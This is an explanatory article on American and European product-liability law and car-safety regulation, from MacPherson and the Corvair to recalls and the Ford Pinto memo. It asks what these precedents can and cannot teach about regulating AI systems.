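# AI systems and defective products: what car safety and other product regulation can and cannot teach

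## What is a defective product, and who deals with one?

In law, a product is defective if a flaw in its manufacture, design or warnings makes it unreasonably dangerous. Product liability law lets people injured by such a product claim damages in court from those who made or sold it. Government agencies write safety rules and order repairs, and consumer groups press agencies and manufacturers to act.

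People on several sides of the debate over artificial intelligence compare AI systems with defective products. They most often cite the American car of the 1960s, which the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked in a 1965 book, a year before Congress put car design under federal safety rules. They usually propose doing to AI what worked on cars. Judging that proposal requires knowing what courts and regulators did, and they worked out much of their approach on other products, including lawn mowers, soda bottles and power tools.

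### Three kinds of defect

The standard American list of product defects has three categories: manufacturing, design and warning. It comes from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Restatements are summaries of the law that bind nobody until a court adopts them, though courts often do. The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a ruling about a construction loader, includes a household example of each category.

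A manufacturing defect is a flaw in an individual unit. The court's example is the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes for no apparent reason. An investigator can find the flaw by comparing the bottle with the maker's plans or with other bottles. A design defect is a danger built into every unit, such as an unguarded hole in a power lawn mower, which is the court's example. Comparing one mower with another won't reveal the defect, because the plans call for the hole and every mower has it. The court's example of a warning defect is a telescope with poor instructions for fitting its sun filter. Every part may be sound, but a buyer who assembles it wrongly can still end up looking at the sun without the filter's protection.

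Each category of defect requires different proof. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints a 2007 Texas case about a Ford pickup whose rear axle came apart in a crash. The owner claimed that the axle failure caused the crash, while Ford claimed that the crash caused the axle failure. A jury sided with the owner and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the part departed from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect.

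### Two tests for a bad design

Courts judge designs by two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. For example, a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight fails this test. Jurors can apply the test without hearing from an engineer.

The test has two weaknesses. First, people expect obvious dangers, so a maker could defend almost any hazard by leaving it in plain view, like the hole in the mower. California's courts therefore let a jury find a design defective even when it meets consumers' expectations. Second, buyers often don't know how safe a product could be. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), a Camaro's front wheel broke loose in a collision, and the driver said it had crushed the floor into her ankles. The Supreme Court of California held that people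 cannot know from everyday experience how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash, so the jury should not have been told to consider consumer expectations. The court let the driver keep her $1.65 million because the mistake had probably not changed the verdict.

A plaintiff can lose a case by picking the wrong test. In December 2018 Mallory Harcourt, heavily pregnant, left her key fob in a Tesla Model X that she had owned for four days. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car in gear and drove it into her. At trial her side relied only on the consumer expectations test. The trial judge threw the claim out, reasoning that ordinary drivers have no settled expectations about the car's combination of safety features, which included an optional PIN code. The California Court of Appeal upheld that result in *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). The trial judge had acknowledged that Harcourt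 "may be right" that the car was defective, but she had given up the test that might have shown it.

Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, a design is defective if a safer feasible design would have prevented enough harm to outweigh its added cost and any drawbacks. In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California listed what jurors may weigh: how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and its buyers.

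In an invented case, a carmaker sells a million cars without a part that would have cost $10 per car, or $10 million in all. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its current version, puts the value of preventing one death at $14.2 million. (This figure adds up what many people would pay for small cuts in their own risk. It is not the price of any particular person's life.) The part would therefore break even at about 0.7 deaths prevented. If it would have prevented even one death over the life of those million cars, it was worth more than it cost, and leaving it out makes the design defective.

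The answer depends on the inputs. At 200 dollars per car, the part costs 200 million dollars and would have to prevent 15 deaths to pay for itself. If the part costs 10 dollars but jams a door in some crashes, so that it prevents five deaths and causes five others, the maker was right to leave it out. The answer also depends on the value assigned to a life. The department's figure was $9.9 million for 2016 and $10.2 million for 2017, so a 10-dollar part that prevented exactly one death would have been worth adding under the 2017 figure but not the 2016 one.

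A real jury does not have to use the federal figure, and it would count injuries as well as deaths. It also needs evidence for the number of deaths, which the experts usually dispute.

Much depends on who must prove what. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Supreme Court of California put this burden on the maker because the maker is the one who knows what the alternatives would have cost. The newer Restatement instead defines a design defect by a "reasonable alternative design" that the maker failed to adopt. As CALI notes, that wording is controversial, partly because it seems to leave the injured person to come up with the alternative. Texas does require the injured person to prove that there was one. In the invented case, the carmaker in California would have to show that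 the 10-dollar part was not worth fitting, while in Texas the widow would have to hire an engineer to show that it was.

European law starts closer to the first test. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes the EU's standard as the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and treats the American search for an alternative design as one possible way to meet it. The word "entitled" helps with the lawn mower example, because people can be entitled to more safety than they have learned to expect.

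### How makers became liable

In the nineteenth century, a maker generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer, so one that sold through a dealer was rarely liable to the person its product injured. In the English case usually cited for this rule, from 1842, a man injured when a mail coach broke down had no claim against the contractor who had supplied it. The American turning point was the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was thrown from his car when a wooden wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm, had not inspected it, and had sold the car to a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that none of this excused Buick. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it, the maker owes those people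 care. The chief judge dissented, objecting that no earlier New York case had gone so far and that the supplier had delivered 80,000 wheels without one proving to be of bad wood. Cardozo's view prevailed, and a textbook cited in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law-review article, credits the ruling with substantially abolishing the requirement that an injured person have a contract with the maker in negligence cases.

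MacPherson still had to show that Buick was careless, but William Greenman's case removed that burden. His wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. While he was shaping a chalice on it, the wood flew out and hit him in the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate set screws. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), the Supreme Court of California upheld his $65,000 award and announced a rule of strict liability, under which a maker is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even without proof that the maker was careless. The court said the rule was meant to put the cost of injuries on the companies that sell defective products, because the people who get hurt cannot protect themselves. Two years later the American Law Institute endorsed a similar rule, and according to CALI the vast majority of states adopted it.

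It is debatable how strict this is for designs. In *Barker*, an association of California trial lawyers objected that weighing costs against risks reintroduces negligence. The Supreme Court of California answered that jurors judge the product, with hindsight, and not the maker's conduct. The distinction is real but small, because a jury that weighs a 10-dollar part against the deaths it would have prevented makes much the same calculation as a jury asking whether a sensible engineer would have fitted it. Hindsight and the shifted burden of proof probably matter more to the injured person than the word "strict".

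### What regulators can do

A lawsuit starts after somebody is hurt, though the threat of one may make a company careful beforehand. Regulators can act earlier, using three main tools. A safety standard is a binding rule on how a product must perform or be built before it can be sold. In a recall, the maker pays to repair, replace or withdraw products already sold. Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until a regulator has judged the evidence of its safety.

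| Tool | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (cars); Consumer Product Safety Commission (household goods) | EU legislation, with technical detail from European standards bodies |
| Recalls | The same two agencies; Food and Drug Administration (drugs, medical devices) | National authorities; for cars, also the European Commission |
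| Premarket approval | Food and Drug Administration (new drugs, riskiest medical devices) | National authorities (new car models); European Commission, advised by the European Medicines Agency (many medicines) |

Under the American system of self-certification, a carmaker declares that its own cars meet the standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for each new type of car before selling it. "Regulate AI like cars" could therefore mean either system.

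A regulator also needs enough members to use its legal powers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed three Democratic commissioners, and a resignation in August 2025 then left the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, as the only member for about a year (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The quorum returned when a third commissioner took office on September 8 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). In the meantime, the US Supreme Court had overruled the precedent that let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal. Feldman welcomed the ruling for making officials accountable to the President (*Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision*, 2026). The ruling also makes it easier for a President to redirect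 such an agency.

### What public advocates add

Advocates cannot order a recall, but they can use public embarrassment to push for one. The non-profit Consumer Reports tests and rates products for its readers and also investigates the regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Its article *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former CPSC employees fear more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever. Consumer Reports followed it with a petition, *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), and Scripps News then covered the issue on television in *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog* (2026).

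According to the petition, safety rules have stalled or disappeared, and recalls cannot replace standards that keep dangerous products out of shops. Feldman boasts of "unprecedented enforcement". Both could be right, since an agency can pursue dangerous products aggressively while writing few new rules. Former employees know the agency well but are hardly neutral about the cuts.

Advocates also go to court. Some sue agencies that miss deadlines set by Congress, and others file briefs in other people's cases, as the trial lawyers did in *Barker*. Industry groups file briefs too. In *Soule*, a product-liability council asked the Supreme Court of California to drop the consumer-expectations test and judge every design by risk and benefit, but the court refused.

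### What an analogy has to show

*MacPherson* is also a good model of arguing from old cases to a new one. The precedents that helped MacPherson involved a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn that blew up in a restaurant. These products don't look like a car, but in Cardozo's opinion they shared with it the facts that had justified liability: carelessness in making the thing would put lives at risk, and the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it. Cardozo set aside the precedents about stage coaches, which look far more like cars, because the conditions of travel had changed.

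By the same standard, a remedy for defective products will work on AI only if the feature that made it work before is also present. A recall works when the maker can reach the units it has sold and has a fix to offer. Risk-utility weighing needs a safer design that somebody can describe and cost; the driver in *Soule* could point to the Ford Mustang's bracket. Premarket approval depends on tests that predict how the product will behave once people use it, and damages depend on tracing an injury to a product whose maker can pay. Cars and AI systems both make large companies rich and both spread faster than the rules for them, but these similarities don't show that a remedy will carry over. Physical differences between a chatbot and a car don't rule one out either, since liability for defective products also covered the coffee urn.

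## How did carmakers become answerable for the safety of their designs?

In 1965, 47,089 people died on American roads, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Police, carmakers and most safety officials blamed drivers and relied on the "three Es": engineering better roads, enforcing traffic law and educating drivers. A carmaker could be liable for a wheel that crumbled, as Buick was in *MacPherson*, but few people expected it to answer for a dashboard that fractured a passenger's skull in a crash the car had not caused. By 1968 Congress had put car design under federal rules, and a federal appeals court had held that carmakers must design for crashes.

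### The second collision

In a crash, the car first hits a tree or another car. A moment later, in the "second collision", the people inside hit the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windscreen. A driver's mistake often causes the first collision, but how badly the second one hurts people depends largely on how the car was designed.

In a crash, the distance over which a body stops matters most. Suppose a car hits a wall at 30 miles an hour and its front crumples by two feet. A belted passenger slows down with the car and feels an average force of about 15 times body weight. An unbelted passenger keeps moving at 30 miles an hour until he or she hits the dashboard. The average force is then about 180 times body weight if the dashboard gives by two inches, but about 60 times if it gives by six.

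Researchers understood this well before Nader wrote about it. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot, published a study in 1942 of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand very large forces if the surface it lands on gives way and spreads the load. John Stapp, an Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to find out how sudden a stop a strapped-in person could tolerate.

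Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'*, an essay hostile to Nader, recounts that American doctors were campaigning for safer car designs by the mid-1950s. The doctors treated crash victims and usually did not know what had happened on the road. They asked carmakers for padded dashboards, collapsible steering columns, safety glass and stronger door latches. In 1956 Harold Katz, a Chicago lawyer, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that a carmaker that ignored such measures was negligent and could be sued.

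General Motors (GM) disagreed. In 1961 its president, John Gordon, told a safety congress that giving up on teaching drivers and trying to make collisions harmless was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore—And It is a Good Thing* (O'Shea, 2020), an admiring essay on Nader, takes the quotation from Nader's book.

### Nader, the Corvair and General Motors

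Nader read Katz's article as a law student and telephoned him in delight. Nader published his own version in *The Nation* in 1959. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Labor Department official, hired him to write a report on road safety. Senator Abraham Ribicoff then took him on as an unpaid adviser for hearings that opened in March 1965. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November.

The first chapter of *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a small GM car with its engine in the back. The 1960–63 models had rear swing axles, which could let a wheel tuck under the car in a hard turn and make the tail slide out. Instead of fitting a front anti-roll bar as standard, GM relied on unusual tyre pressures of 15 pounds per square inch in front and 26 behind. An owner who inflated all four tyres equally, as on most cars, made the Corvair more likely to spin. Injured people had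 already filed more than 100 lawsuits over the car.

The rest of the book was about the whole industry. Nader complained of steering assemblies that injured drivers, chrome that dazzled them, and gear levers that put Reverse next to Low. By his figures, which O'Shea repeats, carmakers spent 23 cents per car on safety research and about $700 per car on the annual model change, most of it styling.

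GM had already handled questions about its safety spending badly. In July 1965 Senator Robert Kennedy asked its chairman and its president how much the company spent on safety. They eventually said $1.25 million, and Kennedy got them to admit that the year's profit was $1.7 billion. The comparison was unfair, because the $1.25 million covered only research outside the company. GM later put its total at $193 million a year, including engineering, testing and driver training, but this correction came too late to matter.

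GM then hired private investigators to find out who Nader was working for and to collect damaging information about him. They told his friends and acquaintances that they were vetting him for a job, and asked about his private life. Nader also accused GM of tapping his telephone, making threatening calls and sending women to entrap him. After the investigation became public, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to him before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Nader sued for invasion of privacy, and GM settled for $425,000, which he used to set up the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group.

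Dan Cordtz, who covered the story for *Fortune*, reported that many supporters of a safety law thought GM's conduct had done more than anything else to get a tough law through Congress. President Johnson signed the law on September 9, 1966.

### What the 1966 Act allowed the government to do

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required the government to write safety standards for new vehicles. The agency that writes them has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms". In practice, the last condition means a test that any competent laboratory can repeat. For example, one standard says that the steering column may move no more than five inches back towards the driver in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet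 the standards, and NHTSA can buy a car and run the same test to check.

The Act also required carmakers to notify owners of safety defects. In 1974 Congress required them to repair those defects free of charge, which created the modern US car recall.

Congress kept lawsuits alongside the new standards. Under a clause in the Act, a maker that complies with every federal standard can still be liable to an injured person under the common law, the law that judges have built up case by case. That clause soon mattered in a lawsuit brought by a man who had been hurt in a Corvair.

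### Larsen and the duty to design for a crash

On February 18, 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair in Michigan when he had a head-on collision. The steering mechanism shot backwards and hit him in the head. He complained that the solid steering shaft, which began 2.7 inches in front of the front tyres and ended in front of the driver's face, would be driven towards the driver in a head-on crash. He did not claim that the car had caused the collision.

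GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer in a crash, and it had a strong precedent. In 1966 another federal appeals court had ruled in a separate case against GM that a car's intended purpose "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects", even if the maker can foresee them. Larsen's trial judge agreed with GM and dismissed his claim.

In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit reversed the trial judge. The court pointed out that some cars will inevitably crash in normal use, and cited estimates that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some point be in an accident that injured or killed someone. It held that a carmaker that knows this must take reasonable care to protect the people inside, though it does not have to build a car that is crash-proof or that floats.

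The duty is workable because the maker pays only for the extra harm caused by the design. If a driver would have broken a leg in a well-designed car but suffered brain damage in a badly designed one, the maker is liable for the brain damage but not for the leg. GM objected that such a split is hard to calculate. The Eighth Circuit answered that courts regularly divide damages, and that difficulty was no reason to leave an injured man without compensation.

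The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the Corvair's steering column was defective, and sent the case back without deciding whether it was. They relied on ordinary negligence and left strict liability to the states. Even so, in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company*, the same court later called *Larsen* the landmark decision on the subject. The driver in *Soule*, whose car's floor crushed her ankles, was making the same kind of claim 26 years after Larsen won his appeal.

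### The airbag rule goes to court

The agency found it much harder to require a new technology than one that carmakers already had. Its Standard 208, issued in 1967, at first required seat belts in every car. Most people didn't wear them; as late as 1981 only about 11 percent did. The agency therefore turned to airbags and to belts that close around the occupant automatically. These "passive restraints" protect people even if they do nothing.

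| Year | What happened to Standard 208 |
|---|---|
| 1972 | The agency requires passive restraints in cars built after August 1975. Until then, makers may instead fit belts with a device that stops the car from starting until people buckle up. |
| 1974 | Drivers hate the device, and Congress forbids the agency to require it. |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the passive-restraint rule, fearing public resistance. |
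| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, brings it back, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. |
| 1981 | Under Secretary Andrew Lewis, the agency repeals it. |

The agency had a respectable argument for the repeal. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and had estimated that passive restraints could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 carmakers planned to meet the rule with automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency did not think it made sense to impose a cost of about $1 billion for belts that people might not use.

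State Farm, an insurance company, challenged the repeal and won in the US Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts made the rule ineffective, the agency should have considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the value of automatic belts too quickly. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a safety standard with evidence and reasons, just as it must when adopting one, but it did not order the government to require airbags.

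The replacement rule, as the Justice Department later described it to the court, phased passive restraints into all new cars over four years from September 1986. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts. Carmakers, who had fought the government over airbags for more than a decade, now lobbied state legislatures for seat-belt laws. Congress passed a law requiring airbags in 1991, 22 years after the Transportation Department first proposed passive restraints.

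### Why the agency turned to recalls

The lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that fights like this changed the agency's work. In its early years it mainly wrote standards, but from the mid-1970s it wrote few ambitious ones and put its effort into recalls.

They blamed the way courts treated new standards and recalls. A new standard is a prediction about cars not yet built, and a carmaker could sue before the rule took effect and challenge any weakness in the evidence. In 1972 one appeals court accepted the case for passive restraints but still sent the rule back, because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court struck down key parts of a truck-brake standard when trucks built to meet it were already on the road. In a recall case, the agency only had to show that parts were failing in significant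 numbers, and judges usually sided with it. Judges and politicians also found it easy to accept that a company should fix what it broke.

Mashaw and Harfst thought NHTSA's shift from setting standards to relying on recalls was bad for safety. A recall brings a faulty car up to the safety level its maker intended, while a standard can raise that level for every car. Broken parts also cause only a small share of crashes. NHTSA did later return to setting standards, and required electronic stability control, which helps to stop skids, on all new cars from the 2012 model year. But the argument still matters to anyone who wants to model a new regulator on NHTSA, because the legal power to write standards is of little use if every standard takes a decade to defend.

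### What happened to the death rate

In 1966, 5.50 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, a fall of 80 percent. The rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half*. If the 1966 rate had still applied in 2024, about 181,000 people would have died that year instead of 39,254.

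Regulation can't explain the whole fall, because the rate was dropping long before 1966. According to the FHWA table, it fell from 16.98 in 1925 to 4.92 in 1961, or about 3.4 percent a year. From 1966 to 2014 it fell by about 3.3 percent a year. Those two averages alone don't show that the Act had any effect. But the rate had risen 12 percent in the five years before the Act, and the earlier decline might not have resumed on its own.

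NHTSA estimates the effect of vehicle technology separately. It starts with records of people who died and calculates how many more would have died without the safety equipment. Suppose a device halves the risk of death in a given crash, and 100 people died despite using it. Without it, about 200 would have died, so the device saved about 100 lives. The agency repeats this calculation for each technology and each year. According to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015), the estimated total for 1960 to 2012 was 613,501 lives saved, including 329,715 by seat belts. The trade magazine Collision Repair Mag reports that a newer study estimated more than 860,000 lives saved from 1968 to 2019.

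These are estimates by the regulator whose work they evaluate. The journalist Christopher Jensen reported that the agency has said no database could support an exact count. The lives saved by seat belts also can't be credited to the design rule alone. New cars had belts for years before most people wore them, and use climbed only after states began passing belt laws in 1984.

Campaigners often use a much larger figure of 3.5 million lives saved over 50 years. That is roughly the result if you assume the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level until 2015 and credit regulation with the entire difference. But better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving also reduced deaths. NHTSA has separately estimated that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56 percent lower risk of death for its occupants than one in the late 1950s. Over the same period the death rate per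 mile fell by 78 percent. A more plausible division, based on these figures, is that better vehicles, including the belts people wore in them, cut the rate roughly in half, and everything else cut it in half again.

Even that smaller share was worth the money. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a study for NHTSA, estimates that the safety technologies cost about $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. Most of that sum is the value placed on longer and healthier lives, but the avoided economic losses alone, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged cars, come to $3.7 trillion.

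### Did drivers use up the gains?

NHTSA's calculation for belts and airbags assumes that the same crashes would have happened without them. The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed this assumption in 1975, arguing that drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as getting home sooner. If a belt makes a crash less deadly, driving fast becomes less dangerous for the driver, so some people will drive faster and crash more often. Pedestrians, whom belts don't protect, would then be worse off.

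Peltzman used the pattern of road deaths before the federal standards to project what would have happened without them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the required devices, but he found no reduction in total deaths. His figures over time suggested that the standards had saved some people inside cars while increasing pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, though he did not find that pattern when he compared states.

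Peltzman's result depends heavily on the projection, and he had only a few years of data from after the standards, when many cars on the road were still old ones. Later evidence is mostly against a complete offset. In a 2003 comparison of American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the government claimed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people. Pedestrian deaths per head of population also fell by 41 percent between 1975 and 1997, as belts and airbags spread. This counts against Peltzman's conclusion but doesn't refute it, since people may have walked less.

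Some evidence supports him. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering followed individual drivers in a 2006 study and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips. That trade is more plausible for antilock brakes, which a driver can feel working, than for a steering column that protects the driver only in a crash. Drivers probably offset part, but not all, of the safety gain from some devices.

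### How much of this was Nader's doing?

Quillette calls the usual story of the lone campaigner a mythology, and it is largely right. Doctors and researchers had developed the theory, Katz had supplied the legal argument, and Moynihan kept Nader on a government salary while Nader advised Ribicoff. Some of the best improvements also came before the Act. Kenneth Roberts, a little-known Alabama congressman, had got the government to require safety equipment in the cars it bought, and carmakers then put most of that equipment in the cars they sold to the public. Skeels (1966), in *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column*, describes a collapsing column that was standard on every 1967 GM car, a year before the first federal standards for new cars took effect. NHTSA estimates that such columns had saved 79,989 lives by 2012, more than any other technology except seat belts.

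This weakens the claim that Nader alone brought about the change more than it weakens the case for regulation. The government's buying rules also put pressure on carmakers, though they drew less attention. Simons and colleagues tried to separate what carmakers did voluntarily from what the federal standards made them do, and attributed 63 percent of the benefits to the standards. That division depends partly on a judgement about timing, because a company may fit a device early when it expects a rule.

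Quillette has a stronger argument about drivers, which is that Canada, Australia and Britain moved faster than the United States on compulsory belt use and drunk driving, and their road deaths fell faster. Nader opposed compulsory belt use, telling a government hearing in 1983 that Prohibition had shown such laws don't work. He was wrong, and the delay probably led to many deaths.

He was also at least partly wrong about the Corvair. In 1971 NHTSA tested a 1963 model against four contemporary cars: a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen Beetle and a Renault Dauphine. It also examined accident records and GM's internal documents, and had three independent engineers review the work. In 1972 it published its conclusion that the early Corvair was not abnormally likely to skid out of control or roll over, and handled at least as well as some of its competitors. That is a modest standard,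 since the Beetle and the Dauphine also had rear engines and swing axles. The tests also covered only how the car behaved before a crash, so they had no bearing on the steering shaft that hit Larsen.

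## Why did known car defects go uncorrected for years?

General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could shut off the engine on the road. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, gave carmakers false test results for about 15 years. Ford's crash tests split the Pinto's fuel tank before the car went on sale in 1970, but Ford did not recall it until 1978. NHTSA had the power to order a recall in all three cases but used it late or not at all.

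### From complaint to recall

Many investigations begin with complaints from owners. In early December 2026, NHTSA was looking into nearly 262,000 Jeep Grand Cherokees from the 2023 model year after owners reported trouble with the brake booster, which multiplies the force of the driver's foot on the pedal (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 262,000 Jeep SUVs face federal review over potential brake assist failure*).

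NHTSA also depends on carmakers for information about defects. A company that finds a safety defect in its product must tell the agency within five working days. After Firestone tyres came apart on Ford Explorers and killed more than 200 people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that also requires carmakers to send regular "early-warning" reports. These give the number of deaths and injuries that people have blamed on the company's cars, along with the number of complaints and warranty repairs.

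NHTSA's defects office sorts through this material and decides what to investigate. Anyone can petition the office to open a case, and it is supposed to answer within 120 days. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators mostly question the company and study its data. If they still suspect a defect, they do an engineering analysis, which can include testing parts. They then ask the company for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can order one, but if the company ignores the order, the government has to sue and prove the defect from scratch in court.

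In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). Often the carmaker had agreed to a recall after informal talks. Such agreements save years of litigation, but they also mean the system works best when the company cooperates.

### What the government has to prove

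The 1966 Act defined a defect only as including "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials", so a federal appeals court had to decide what counted as one in a case about wheels on GM pickup trucks. Nader had written to the agency in September 1968 about an accident in which a wheel failed and someone was hurt. GM told investigators that its records showed 53 failures. Government lawyers later obtained 2,361 unverified reports of failures from the company, according to a document on the website of the Center for Auto Safety, Nader's advocacy group.

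GM blamed the wheel failures on owners who had put heavy campers on their trucks. It argued that a wheel isn't defective if it breaks only when people ignore the manual. The government argued that the cause of the failures didn't matter. Judge Leventhal rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the opinion known as "Wheels". He held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, which includes any misuse the maker should have foreseen. GM's own lawyer had conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". The company had also put a plate on every truck giving a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although trucks with these wheels could safely weigh no more than 6,700.

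A part isn't defective if it fails from ordinary wear or from abuse that nobody could foresee, such as loading a wheel to four times its limit. But the maker has to prove such abuse. For a part meant to last as long as the truck, the government only has to count failures. It doesn't have to explain why the part broke or compare the design with a safer one, as the risk-utility test requires. The court sent the case back for a trial on how badly the owners had overloaded their trucks.

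The number of failures doesn't have to be large, either. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took "significant" to mean more than trivial, even if only a small share of the cars had failed. The case was about cars that skidded when their rear brakes locked. GM still won, so a low legal threshold doesn't guarantee the agency a win once a company decides to fight.

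### How many recalled cars get repaired

Once a recall begins, the maker has 60 days to write to owners. Dealers do the repairs, and the maker reports on their progress to NHTSA for about five years. When the agency calculates the completion rate, it excludes cars that have been scrapped or exported or have disappeared. If a company recalls 100,000 cars, 10,000 are excluded, and dealers repair 54,900 of the remaining 90,000, the rate is 61 percent.

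NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that owners had brought in an average of 61 percent of the vehicles that major carmakers recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. The figures come from the carmakers, and the agency can't check them. Federal law doesn't require individual owners to get the repair, and many older cars have changed hands several times and are no longer taken to a dealer. Delays also lower the repair rate, from roughly 80 percent of cars when a fix was ready within 60 days to about half when owners had to wait a year.

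So even a prompt recall leaves a large number of dangerous cars on the road. The recalls in the cases below were not prompt.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a larger Ford hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles an hour. The fuel tank burst and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned.

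The Ford Pinto's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of crush space. At the trial in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the jury heard that Ford's prototypes had failed rear-impact tests at about 20 miles per hour, and that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank in rear impacts at up to 38 miles per hour. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million for his injuries and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1981.

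Most people who know the story know it through a memo. In 1973 two Ford employees compared the cost of preventing certain fuel leaks with the value of the harm that the leaks would cause:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
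| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Safer fuel systems | 12.5 million cars and light trucks | $11 | $137.5 million |

In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* presented Ford's cost-benefit memo as the company's reason for not fixing the Pinto. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, rebutted that account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered 12.5 million vehicles, a year's worth of cars and light trucks from the whole industry. Ford wrote it for NHTSA to argue against a proposed safety standard, and took the figure of $200,000 per death from NHTSA's own estimate of what a road death cost society. The judge in *Grimshaw* did not let the plaintiffs use the memo to support punitive damages.

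The result depends almost entirely on the value assigned to a life. With the other figures held constant, the change pays for itself if that value is more than about $690,000. Ford used the official figure at the time, which was far too low by today's standard. At the Transportation Department's current $14.2 million, preventing the 180 deaths would be worth about $2.6 billion, while the parts would cost about $1 billion after adjusting for inflation since 1973.

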